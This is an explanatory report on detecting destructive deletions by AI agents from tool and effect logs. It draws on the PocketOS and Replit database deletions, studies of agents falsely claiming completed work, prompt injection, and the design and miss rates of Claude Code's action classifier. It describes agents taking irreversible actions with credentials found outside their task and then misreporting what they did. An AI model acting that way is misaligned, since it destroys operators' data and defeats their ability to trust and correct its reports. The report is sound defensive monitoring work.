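# Detecting destructive deletions and bulk changes from AI agents' tool logs

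## How an agent's tool call becomes a deletion

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act through tools over several steps. Developers use agents for jobs such as editing code, tidying folders, changing databases and managing rented servers, and some of that work deletes or overwrites data. Usually somebody wanted the deletion, but occasionally the action is destructive, meaning that it removes something that no authorised person wanted gone and that nobody can restore in acceptable time. The operator (the person or company that runs the agent) then needs to find out quickly. The agent's own description of its work is a poor source for this, so detection from tool logs relies on records of what the agent requested and what changed as a result.

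### Models, harnesses and tools

An agent's language model takes in and produces only text, so it cannot open a file or contact a server itself. A second program, the harness, gives the model a list of tools, finds any request to use one in the model's output, passes the request on for execution and returns the result to the model as text. Each such request is a tool call. It names a tool, which is a function, and supplies values for the tool's arguments. A tool for deleting files might take one argument, the file's location. A shell tool also takes one argument, but that argument can be any command that the computer's command line accepts, so the same tool can delete a folder, install software or send a request over the internet. A session is one continuous run of the agent, including its instructions, its tool calls and their results.

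To use tools that act on somebody else's computers, an agent often needs a credential (a password, key or token) that proves it may do what it asks. Most online services accept requests from other programs through an API (application programming interface). An API token is a string of characters that a program sends with each request, and any person or program that has the string can use it.

Harnesses and services increasingly connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that means developers don't have to write a separate connector for every pairing. The November 2025 edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), distinguishes the host (the application that contains the language model), the client (a connector inside the host) and the server (a service that offers tools or data). In this report, the harness is the host with its clients. The two most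 important requests are `tools/list`, which fetches the tools on offer, and `tools/call`, which runs one of them. Zuplo, a vendor of API software, explains both in its glossary. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can pick and run a tool from context, without a person naming it.

The July 2026 edition of the Model Context Protocol changed what a server can log. Credentials now travel with each request rather than belonging to a connection, and a server may vary the list of tools it offers according to what the credential permits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also removed the protocol's own sessions and the header that carried the session number. Calls now reach the server separately, and the protocol no longer supplies a number that links calls from the same run. An operator who wants to group them needs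 the harness to add an identifier.

### An agent at PocketOS

In April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. Production is the live system that customers depend on, and staging is a separate copy where developers test changes.

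Most of the story comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who posted an account on X the next day. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. To fix the mismatch, it deleted a Railway volume, a unit of storage that works much like a disk. The deletion required an API token, which the agent searched for and found in a file unrelated to the task.

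PocketOS had created that token only to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses at which its services appear). The token also worked for every other operation on Railway's API, including deleting storage volumes, which Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew. In Railway's published reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token covered the whole account, the broadest access Railway grants. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

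### From request to effect

The deletion began as text. The model wrote out a command for `curl`, a standard program that sends requests over the web, and nothing had yet happened to the volume. The command contained the token and one line in GraphQL, the query language that Railway's API uses:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

In GraphQL, a mutation is a request that changes something. The only argument here is the volume's identifier, so a reader who does not already know which volume that is cannot tell from the line whether it belongs to staging or production, or what is on it.

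Next the harness dispatched the request. Before dispatching a call, a harness can compare it with a list of forbidden commands or pause to ask a person for approval. Crane cites Cursor's documentation, which advertises guardrails against shell commands that could destroy a production environment, but none of them stopped this command. The harness can also log the tool's name, the arguments and the time. This log entry is called a request record because it records what the agent requested. It looks the same whether the call succeeds, fails or hangs, unless the harness adds the result later.

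Crane prints the command but not the tool call around it. Since `curl` is a command-line program, the tool was almost certainly Cursor's shell. The shell then started `curl`, which opened a connection to Railway and sent the request. The deletion took place on Railway's computers, so the operating system on the developer's machine could have logged the program starting and the connection opening, but not the deletion. If the agent had run a command that deletes local files, the same operating system could have logged the deletion of each file.

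Railway runs an MCP server that, according to Abdelwahab, offers a fixed set of tools and uses short-lived tokens. The agent bypassed this server and called the API directly, so even a complete log at the MCP server would have had no entry for the deletion.

The target system changed in the fourth step, when Railway's API checked the token, found it valid and deleted the volume. Abdelwahab writes that the API handled the request just as it would have handled one from a person at a command line or an automated build script. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but at that time a deletion through the API took effect at once and the customer could not reverse it. An effect record is a log entry of what changed, made by the operating system or the target system. Any entry Railway's systems made at this moment, with the volume, the time and the token,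 would be one, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reproduces such an entry.

The last step is the report. Ordinarily, the target system's response goes back through the tool to the harness, which passes it to the model as text, and the model writes its next message. The agent's account is everything the model writes about its actions, including its reasoning before a call, its summary at the end and any later explanation. The account therefore begins in the first step, alongside the request, and the two are interleaved when a session is saved in one file. The harness acts on the request, but the text around it has no direct effect on any other system.

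The agent's well-known explanation of the PocketOS deletion came afterwards, when Crane, the founder, asked why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume through the API would affect only staging, and had not checked whether another environment shared the volume. It cited an instruction not to run irreversible commands in git, which tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them, and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane calls this a confession, but the model produced it after the fact in reply to a pointed question, so it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, similarly complains that Crane's whole account relies heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

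### The outage and the recovery

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. He gives no timestamps and doesn't make clear what he timed, though he also mentions a nine-second API call. Within ten minutes he had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X. The backups seemed to have been deleted with the volume, since Railway kept them in the same place and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could still use was three months old.

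The company restored that copy and resumed work with three months of records missing. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. The founder spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a "30-hour outage", but that figure is only the time between the deletion and his post. The same article gives the recovery time as two days.

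According to Good Morning America (2026), the founder announced on Sunday that he had his data back, and Cooper later confirmed that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway had a second set of backups, stored offsite in case of fire or hardware failure. Abdelwahab explains that the API call set off a cascading delete, which removes an item and the items attached to it, and that this made the customer's own backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. What PocketOS could see for itself therefore overstated the loss. Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions through the API.

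### What rests on the founder's word

Abdelwahab reprints the command from Crane's post and confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that Railway's API received the command with a valid token and carried it out, and that Railway recovered the data. Crane is the only source for the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the token's original purpose, the nine seconds, the age of the usable backup and the wording of the admission. Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but he presumably has this from Crane, since Railway hosts the storage and not the Cursor session. Tom's Hardware, reporting after the recovery, had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he posted, which is a reason to read his division of the blame with some care, but not much of a reason to doubt the sequence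 of events.

Reports conflict on the date of the deletion. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reproduces a post by Crane dated 25 April. Crane's account says the deletion happened "yesterday", on a Friday afternoon, which was 24 April. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also give 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Good Morning America also implies that the deletion happened that Saturday.

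The other, more important conflict is over what the agent had been asked to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent was working on "routine infrastructure optimisation" and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Neither phrase appears in Crane's post, and the article names no other source for them. The API call would be identical whether the agent misapplied an instruction to delete things, as the article reports, or had not been asked to delete anything, as in Crane's account.

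Suppose the only evidence of the PocketOS deletion were logs, with no account from the founder and no message from the agent. The harness could have supplied a record of the request, which was a shell command containing the token and the volume identifier. Railway could have supplied a record of the effect, an entry showing that the volume was gone. Together these would establish that a deletion took place, when it happened and which credential was used. They would not necessarily establish that the volume held the live database, that PocketOS had made the token for managing domains, or that nobody had wanted the deletion.

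## Which deletions and changes count as destructive

Logs could have shown that PocketOS lost a storage volume, but a deleted volume is not in itself a sign of trouble, because developers delete test servers, old files and temporary databases every working day. Whether an action is destructive depends on whether anyone can undo the loss in acceptable time, how much the action affects, and whether an authorised person wanted it.

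### Reversibility, extent and consent

An obvious test is whether the loss is permanent. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) includes such a rule for a model that checks a coding agent's actions against a written policy. The rule covers any action that permanently deletes files, database records or stored objects instead of moving them to a recoverable trash. Two language models, Opus and GPT-6, each wrote a version, and both cover generated and temporary files. The Opus version applies "even when a comment calls it safe or generated". A team that wants an alert for every permanent deletion could use such a rule, but most of the alerts would be for data that nobody needs.

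A deletion can also be destructive when the data is recoverable, if restoring it takes too long. PocketOS got its data back, but too late for the rental firms that needed their bookings that Saturday. The acceptable delay depends on what the data is for. A company could wait a week for an archive of old photographs, but perhaps only ten minutes for its payment system.

The number of affected objects isn't enough to show whether a deletion is destructive either. JavaScript projects keep downloaded packages in a folder named `node_modules`, which can hold tens of thousands of files, and a developer who deletes it can download them all again with one command. The PocketOS deletion, by contrast, named a single volume. A monitor (a program that reads the logs and raises alarms) therefore needs to look for both bulk changes and critical assets. A bulk change affects many objects, or a large share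 of a collection, in one or more calls. A critical asset is an object whose loss alone would do serious harm.

The last consideration is whether the user consented. In July 2025, a coding agent on the development platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) uses the case as an example of real data loss. In a test environment, the user might have wanted the same deletion. But an unwanted action need not destroy anything. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes a user's complaint that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had set up a new Google Cloud project, with billing, without permission. The complaint was fair, although no data was missing.

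Consent has to come from somebody entitled to decide about the data, who may not be the person typing. A new employee can ask an agent to delete a shared database even if they have no right to authorize the deletion. Consent also covers only what the person giving it meant, so someone who asks an agent to tidy up old files has not agreed to lose this year's accounts.

An action is destructive when it removes or alters data or resources beyond what an authorised person wanted, and nobody can restore them within an acceptable time. The extent of the damage affects how serious the action is. Losing one page of notes can meet the definition, but it hardly justifies waking an engineer at night.

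### Eight hard cases

Clearing a build cache is normally harmless, however many files it deletes. The cache holds intermediate files generated from source code to make the next build faster, and regenerating them takes a few minutes. Clearing it would be destructive if somebody had put the only copy of something in that folder, or if a hundred developers shared the cache and it took a day to rebuild during a release.

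Many services use **soft deletes**, which hide a record and keep it for a while before removing it for good. Railway's 48-hour undo period works this way. The record can be recovered during that period, but the application that needed it may already be down. If nobody notices in time, the deletion becomes permanent without any further tool call.

**`git reset --hard` over uncommitted work.** This command returns the files that git tracks to a saved version, or commit. Committed work is usually easy to recover from git's history, but git can't recover edits that nobody had committed or staged (marked for the next commit). The command looks the same whether or not such edits exist, and it names no files, so a monitor would have to know the state of the folder just before the command ran to tell whether edits were lost.

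**An SQL `UPDATE` without a `WHERE` clause.** SQL is the usual language for querying and changing databases, and `WHERE` limits a statement to certain rows. Suppose an agent means to cancel one booking and runs this:

`UPDATE bookings SET status = 'cancelled';`

Without a `WHERE` clause, the update cancelled every booking in the table. The number of rows stayed the same, so a monitor that looks for missing rows won't detect the change. The operator needs a backup to restore the old values, unless the database can still roll back the change or keeps earlier values. Developers also leave out `WHERE` on purpose, for instance to fill a new column with a starting value, so a missing `WHERE` is good evidence of a bulk change but no evidence that the change was unwanted.

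**Overwriting a file with nothing** reduces its size to zero but leaves its name and location unchanged. The operating system may log this as a write, not a deletion, although the user loses just as much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines harm that agents did to files, lists emptied files alongside source code that agents had replaced with placeholders or invented data.

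**Shortening a backup's retention period.** The retention period is how long a storage service keeps a copy before deleting it. MITRE's *Data Destruction* (2024) gives an example from Amazon's cloud. Someone with permission to change the rules for a bucket (a container for stored objects) can set every object in it to expire after one day. The call only changes a setting, and the storage service deletes the objects later, perhaps long after the agent's session has ended. The operator therefore has some time to reverse the change if a monitor treats it as a possible deletion. Companies also shorten retention for legitimate reasons, to save money or comply with privacy law.

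**Deleting an encryption key.** Encrypted data can't be read without its key, so deleting the key can make a whole database unreadable even though all the data is still on the disk. Some companies do this deliberately to dispose of data quickly. The operator can still recover the data if another copy of the key exists or if the key service imposes a waiting period before deletion.

**A requested deletion can hit the wrong folder.** Suppose a user asks an agent to remove a stray project folder named `~`. On Linux or macOS, the correct command is `rm -rf './~'`. Without the quotation marks and the leading `./`, the command becomes `rm -rf ~`, which deletes the user's home directory because the shell replaces a bare tilde with that directory's path. A monitor that only checked whether the user had asked for a deletion would allow this command. Adversa AI, a security vendor, found shell quoting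 and tilde expansion among the causes in nine public cases where a coding agent destroyed data. It judges that the model's intention was usually correct and routine, such as clearing a cache.

### Attackers and accidents

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, catalogues the techniques of computer attackers in ATT&CK. Its general entry on destroying data, *Data Destruction* (T1485), describes adversaries who "destroy data and files on specific systems or in large numbers on a network" to make systems or services unavailable. The entry is mainly about data that even forensic specialists cannot recover, and it notes that commands such as `rm` often remove only the pointer to a file and leave its contents on the disk. This standard is too strict for an operator who needs a deleted customer database back the same day, even if specialists could eventually recover it. The 2019 version also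 covers the deletion of cloud storage, machine images and database instances.

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry for agents called *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0101). It describes an adversary using an agent's tool "capable of performing mutative operations", meaning a tool that can change things. The rest of the definition repeats T1485 almost word for word, so ATLAS adds a new method of destruction without changing what counts as destruction.

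Both entries require an adversary, and PocketOS had none. Read literally, they exclude an agent that misunderstands its task, even though an attack and a mistake can leave identical logs. Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a web page, and an agent reads the page, follows the instruction and deletes a folder. In another session, the same agent deletes the same folder because it misjudged what was inside. Both times, the harness logs the same command, and the operating system logs the same file deletions under the same user's account. The log sources in MITRE's *Detection of Data Destruction Across Platforms via Mass Overwrite and Deletion Patterns* (2025), such as new processes and file deletions, don't include the reason for a deletion. To tell an attack from a mistake, an investigator would need to know what the model had read before it issued the command.

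An operator who watched only for attackers would miss most of the known harm. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 security incidents involving agents. Incidents without an adversary rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with one rose from 50 to 59, for a total of 109. Researchers staged 89 of the 199 incidents as demonstrations against real products, and another 10 are attack campaigns from threat reports. If all 99 of these were adversarial, then at most 10 of the 72 incidents that harmed somebody in the wild involved an adversary.

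### What agents actually destroyed

The same catalogue attributes 25 incidents to a wrong target, which means the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount. Its example is a deletion at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. It attributes another 27 to unchecked authority, where a comparable human process would have required a confirmation, a limit or narrower permissions. Both groups include incidents other than deletions. One of the catalogue's authors reread 30 random incidents and agreed with the recorded cause in every one, though this is a weak check because the reader was not independent.

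*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* classifies 207 incidents and exploits involving files, of which 44% were harmful writes, 39% were deletions and 17% were leaks of secrets. A monitor that looked only for deletions would have missed the largest group. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the agent's project, to system files, users' own files or secrets. Databases and cloud services raise other problems, and this study of file systems does not measure how common they are.

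The best-known count comes from Cyera, which sells data security products, including one for supervising AI agents. Its researchers, Halamish and Tokarev, collected 7,246 public records, dated between September 2023 and May 2026, from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, safety research, the security press and online discussions. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out relevant cases and group them, and the team reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that they describe as verified and relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

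Halamish and Tokarev count 65 incidents of "deletion & code destruction", including dropped databases, erased git history and dismantled cloud resources. Most involved coding agents that had no confirmation step. The 65 can't safely be treated as a share of the 188 incidents, because the article's three main categories add up to 218, and some incidents may have belonged to more than one. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of 547 problem reports on GitHub, explicitly allows several labels per report for that reason. Halamish and Tokarev don't say whether they did. They also put "silent reverts that undo human work" in a separate group of 23 integrity failures, although such a revert can easily be destructive in the sense used here.

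The individual cases also call for caution. The article says PocketOS permanently lost some of its data, which conflicts with later reports of the recovery. It also blames an outage of about 13 hours at Amazon's cloud business on an AI agent's decision to delete and recreate part of a production environment. According to ICAEW, the British accountancy body, Amazon disputed that account and said the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have led to the same problem with any tool or a manual action.

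Public reports are a skewed sample because a wiped database draws attention, while a company may never disclose a leaked password. Halamish and Tokarev suspect that such cases are underreported. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise after that, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Calculating a rate from these figures would also require knowing how many deletions agents carried out properly.

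Other counts are much lower. Channel Dive reports that StackGen, another vendor, went through almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine documented cases since 2025 in which agents wiped data, deleted databases or destroyed live systems. Adversa AI also found nine, over fourteen months. The gap between nine and 65 probably comes more from what each company searched for and accepted as evidence than from how often agents destroy things. The collections can show which kinds of action to watch for, but they are poor evidence of how common those actions are.

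### Labels on tools

In the Model Context Protocol, server developers can label each tool with annotations, though these aren't necessarily reliable. The harness receives them with the list of tools. In the protocol's current schema, `readOnlyHint` means that the tool does not modify its environment. For a tool that isn't read-only, `destructiveHint` indicates whether it may make destructive updates or only adds things. A tool without annotations counts as able to modify its environment and potentially destructive.

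"Destructive" is broader here than in the definition above. A tool that corrects one letter in a document counts as destructive because the change is not purely additive, even if the user asked for the correction and can undo it. The label does not show how much the tool changes, whether the user agreed to it or whether it can be undone. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post dated March 2026 on what appears to be a development copy of the project's blog, describes a possible `reversibleHint` to distinguish moving something to the trash from deleting it permanently. The current schema has no such label.

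A harness also can't tell from a label whether the label is true. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July specification, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. As the maintainers explain on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. An honest developer can also get a label wrong. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client could do with information it could not trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

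Many servers supply no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Most clients also treat a server as trusted once a user has installed it. The annotations are still useful when a company runs both the server and the harness, because the company then knows who wrote them.

Even an honest label can't show whether a particular call to a general-purpose tool is destructive. The July specification includes a sample tool named `execute_sql`, which takes a region and any SQL query. One call might count the customers and the next might delete them, but both have the same annotation because it applies to the whole tool. If the developer labels the tool destructive, the harness may ask for approval before every harmless query, and people soon start approving out of habit. A read-only label becomes false as soon as somebody uses the tool to change a table.

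Shell commands are harder still to classify, because even the full command may not reveal its effect. What `python cleanup.py` does depends on the script. `rm -rf "$TARGET"/*` depends on the value of a variable, and if the variable is empty, the command starts deleting from the root of the file system. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) shows this limit in a case where the agent OpenClaw purged the emails of a safety director at Meta. She believed that the agent had lost her instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history. With a dedicated email tool and a record of her consent, an auditor could have identified each unapproved deletion, but if the agent had used a shell, the auditor could have flagged only an unapproved shell command, not the emails it deleted.

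The protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group is considering labels that a server would compute for each call. This could help with SQL, since the server receives the query. A shell server would still have trouble labeling the script.

### A classification for individual calls

A monitor can classify a call more accurately than a fixed label can if it combines the call's arguments with information about the target, such as whether a recent backup exists. The classes in the table below describe the loss. Where several apply, the monitor should use the lowest one in the table.

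| Class | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | The call only reads data or adds to it | An SQL `SELECT` query |
| Replaceable loss | Someone can regenerate or restore the data in acceptable time | Clearing a build cache |
| Reversible for a time | The target system keeps the old state for a known period | A soft delete |
| Delayed loss | The call deletes nothing yet, but schedules a deletion or removes a safeguard | Cutting a backup's retention period to one day |
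| Lasting loss | The operator has no copy to restore in acceptable time | `git reset --hard` over uncommitted work |
| Unknown | The call and the target together don't reveal the effect | `python cleanup.py` |

Along with the class, the monitor should record how many objects the call affects, whether any of them is a critical asset, and whether an authorised person approved this particular loss. The approval entry will often be "not known". A lasting loss without known approval is a reason to alert someone, who can then find out whether anyone wanted it.

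The operator has to keep this information up to date. The PocketOS call counted as lasting loss in April 2026, but Railway has since changed its undo rules, so the same request would now count as reversible for a time.

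## Why the monitor should not rely on the agent's own account

A monitor that accepts an agent's account of its own actions relies on the program it is meant to check. Agents often write what they deleted, why it was safe and whether a backup exists. These statements could supply much of the information that this classification needs, and reading them is easier than querying a database or a backup system. The usual way to avoid relying on them is to make the monitor independent of the agent, and "independent" can mean at least four things here.

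### Four senses of independence

The most important design choice is which evidence the monitor reads. A monitor that reads only the agent's closing summary depends entirely on the agent's own account. Request records are better, because a request has to name its real target to have any effect. To delete the PocketOS volume, for example, the agent had to give that volume's identifier. But the model also writes the tool arguments, and the script names, SQL comments and descriptions in them can be misleading. A script named `remove_temp_files.sh` may remove something other than temporary files.

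Only effect records are strictly independent of the model's output, because they depend on what changed and not on what the model wrote. Even an effect record can contain some of the agent's text. For example, a git commit reliably shows which lines changed, but the commit message is part of the agent's account.

The monitor's independence also depends on what judges the evidence. A language model may have been trained similarly to the agent and so have similar blind spots, especially if it is the same model. A fixed rule, such as an alert for every command that drops a database table, does not have this problem.

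If the agent can edit the log, the monitor is again relying on what the agent wrote. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

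Finally, a monitor that looks for worrying statements has little to read if the agent deletes a folder and writes only "Done", or if the model's developer withholds its reasoning. Even professional evaluators can lack access to a model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. Apollo had no access to the reasoning of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

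A monitor can be independent in one of these senses and dependent in the others. For example, a separate model from another company that reads only the agent's summary makes its own judgment, but all its evidence comes from the agent.

### The argument against trusting the account

The argument has four premises:

1. An agent's account can be false or incomplete.
2. The misunderstanding that caused a deletion can also shape the report of it.
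3. Text that an attacker plants can influence both the action and the report.
4. Effect records don't share these causes of error.

If all four hold, a monitor that relies on the agent's account is most likely to fail in the sessions where the agent did harm. That is worse than failing at random, because an error rate measured on ordinary sessions would understate the risk.

### What Replit's agent said about recovery

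The Replit deletion of July 2025 is the clearest public case of an agent giving a false account. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a software investor building an application on the platform. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable (Fortune, 2025).

Lemkin then tried to find out whether he could recover the data. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he writes that Replit told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he adds. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, which doesn't quite match, but in both accounts the data was recoverable and the agent's statement was false.

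Tom's Hardware describes the agent as apparently trying to cover up what it had done. But what it said about recovery made the loss sound worse than it was. Someone who believed it might have started rebuilding the records by hand, or overwritten the recoverable copy with an old backup. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Either way, an operator could check the stored versions of the database to see whether the records could be recovered.

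Under further questioning, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" and "made a catastrophic error in judgment". Like the PocketOS admission, this is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can use the conversation to write a plausible confession regardless of what led it to issue the command. A contrite tone doesn't make a statement reliable either. The agent admitted deleting the data but wrongly said that nobody could restore it.

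### How often agents misreport their work

Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents claim work they have not done. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked for a report on how the agent had scoped its review. A program then checked the tool results to see which files had reached the model. The test was lenient, since a file counted as having reached the model if the results contained a single line found only in that file.

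Agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. It explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% and didn't mention the gap in 27.5%. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file.

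These tasks involved reading files, not deleting them, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 80% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often agents misdescribe deletions. The closest parallel is an agent that claims to have made a check before deleting something, such as confirming that no service still uses a storage volume. A monitor that accepted this claim would be relying on the kind of statement that agents in the study often got wrong.

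Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 runs in which agents handled simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program compared the database at the end of each run with the correct result. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 ended with the agent claiming to have completed an action, such as a refund that the database did not contain. Advani identified these claims by searching for set phrases, and a manual check of 200 failed runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

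Asking a second model to read the transcript did not help much. Advani tested five language models as judges, with several sets of instructions, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65. The judges gave too much weight to confident closing language. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved from 0.576 to 0.640 when Advani removed the closing message, while DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. In another test, three of the judges saw only sequences of API calls, and the best score was 0.54.

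Hiding the agent's account from a judge is not enough if the judge still can't see what changed. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. But they would still have to infer the state of a database that a program could query directly.

Newer agents seem to misreport less. In OpenAI's tests at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra did and was ten times as likely to leave out that its search tool was unavailable. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it, so these ratios are weak evidence of how often either model misreports in normal use. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes the researchers found. That percentage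 is a share of the episodes found, not of all sessions.

The first premise is therefore well supported, although no source here measures it for deletions specifically.

### When the report repeats the mistake

An honest agent would still misreport a deletion it had misunderstood. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, includes an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the deletion had succeeded, the agent would presumably have reported in good faith that it had cancelled the user's job. An effect record would have shown which job was deleted, and perhaps who owned it.

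It would be circular to use PocketOS as another example of how an agent's account can go wrong, because the only evidence that the agent guessed its deletion would affect only staging is its own later explanation. If it did guess that, a summary written straight afterwards would have described the loss of a staging volume.

Advani offers better evidence from Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out long reasoning. It falsely claimed success in 79% of its failed runs, the highest share of the eight models. Advani read its reasoning and found that the model argued that its action should have worked but did not check whether it had. Its report then repeated the error. A tool result can sometimes prevent this by correcting the agent. If the target system had replied "production database deleted", the model might well have noticed.

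An instruction hidden in a web page can affect both an agent's actions and its report of them, because the model writes its next tool call and its final summary from the same text. Current agents still sometimes follow such instructions. OpenAI reports a test by the security company Gray Swan with 1,810 attacks, some of which aimed to destroy data. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The test counted harmful actions but did not check whether the agents' reports changed too, so the claim that hidden instructions can alter reports rests mostly on how language models work. Few of the known harmful incidents involved an attacker, so operators have more reason to worry about ordinary mistakes.

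Effect records can also be wrong or incomplete. PocketOS's backups looked unavailable in Railway's interface when Railway still had copies, and a logging service can lose entries or not cover the system where the deletion happens. But these faults have different causes from errors in the agent's account. Railway's servers would have deleted the volume and logged the same event whether the agent believed it was deleting staging, production or nothing.

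The log is independent of the agent only if the agent's credentials don't let it edit the log or switch it off, so the log needs protection. A record of what changed also can't show whether anyone wanted the deletion. To judge that, the monitor needs the user's messages, which the agent didn't write.

### What Claude Code's classifier reads

Anthropic built a monitor along these lines for Claude Code. As of the March 2026 post, users had to approve commands and file changes by default, but they accepted 93% of the prompts and gradually stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes the decision before the action runs.

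The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes Claude's own messages, the descriptions Claude attaches to its tool calls, and the results that tools return. Anthropic removes Claude's text so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It removes tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive in them. A separate program scans those results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

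Anthropic also found that adding Claude's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced it. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but then it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Without tool results, though, the classifier can't always tell where the agent got its information. If the agent deletes job `abc123`, for example, the identifier could have come from a search or the agent could have made it up.

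The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, then sends anything flagged to a slower stage that reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions. The figures are false positive rates (the share of harmless actions blocked) for real traffic and the share of dangerous actions missed for the other two sets.

| Test set | Actions | First stage only | Both stages |
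|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls from Anthropic employees' normal work: wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that overstepped the user's wishes: missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside: missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The middle row is the relevant one for accidental deletions, and it is also the least certain. Its 17% miss rate represents about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

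In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For instance, it identified that a command would overwrite a branch's history, but treated "clean up the PR" as permission. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of code changes.) Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. These errors come from interpreting the user's words too generously, so a monitor that completely ignored the agent's account would still make them.

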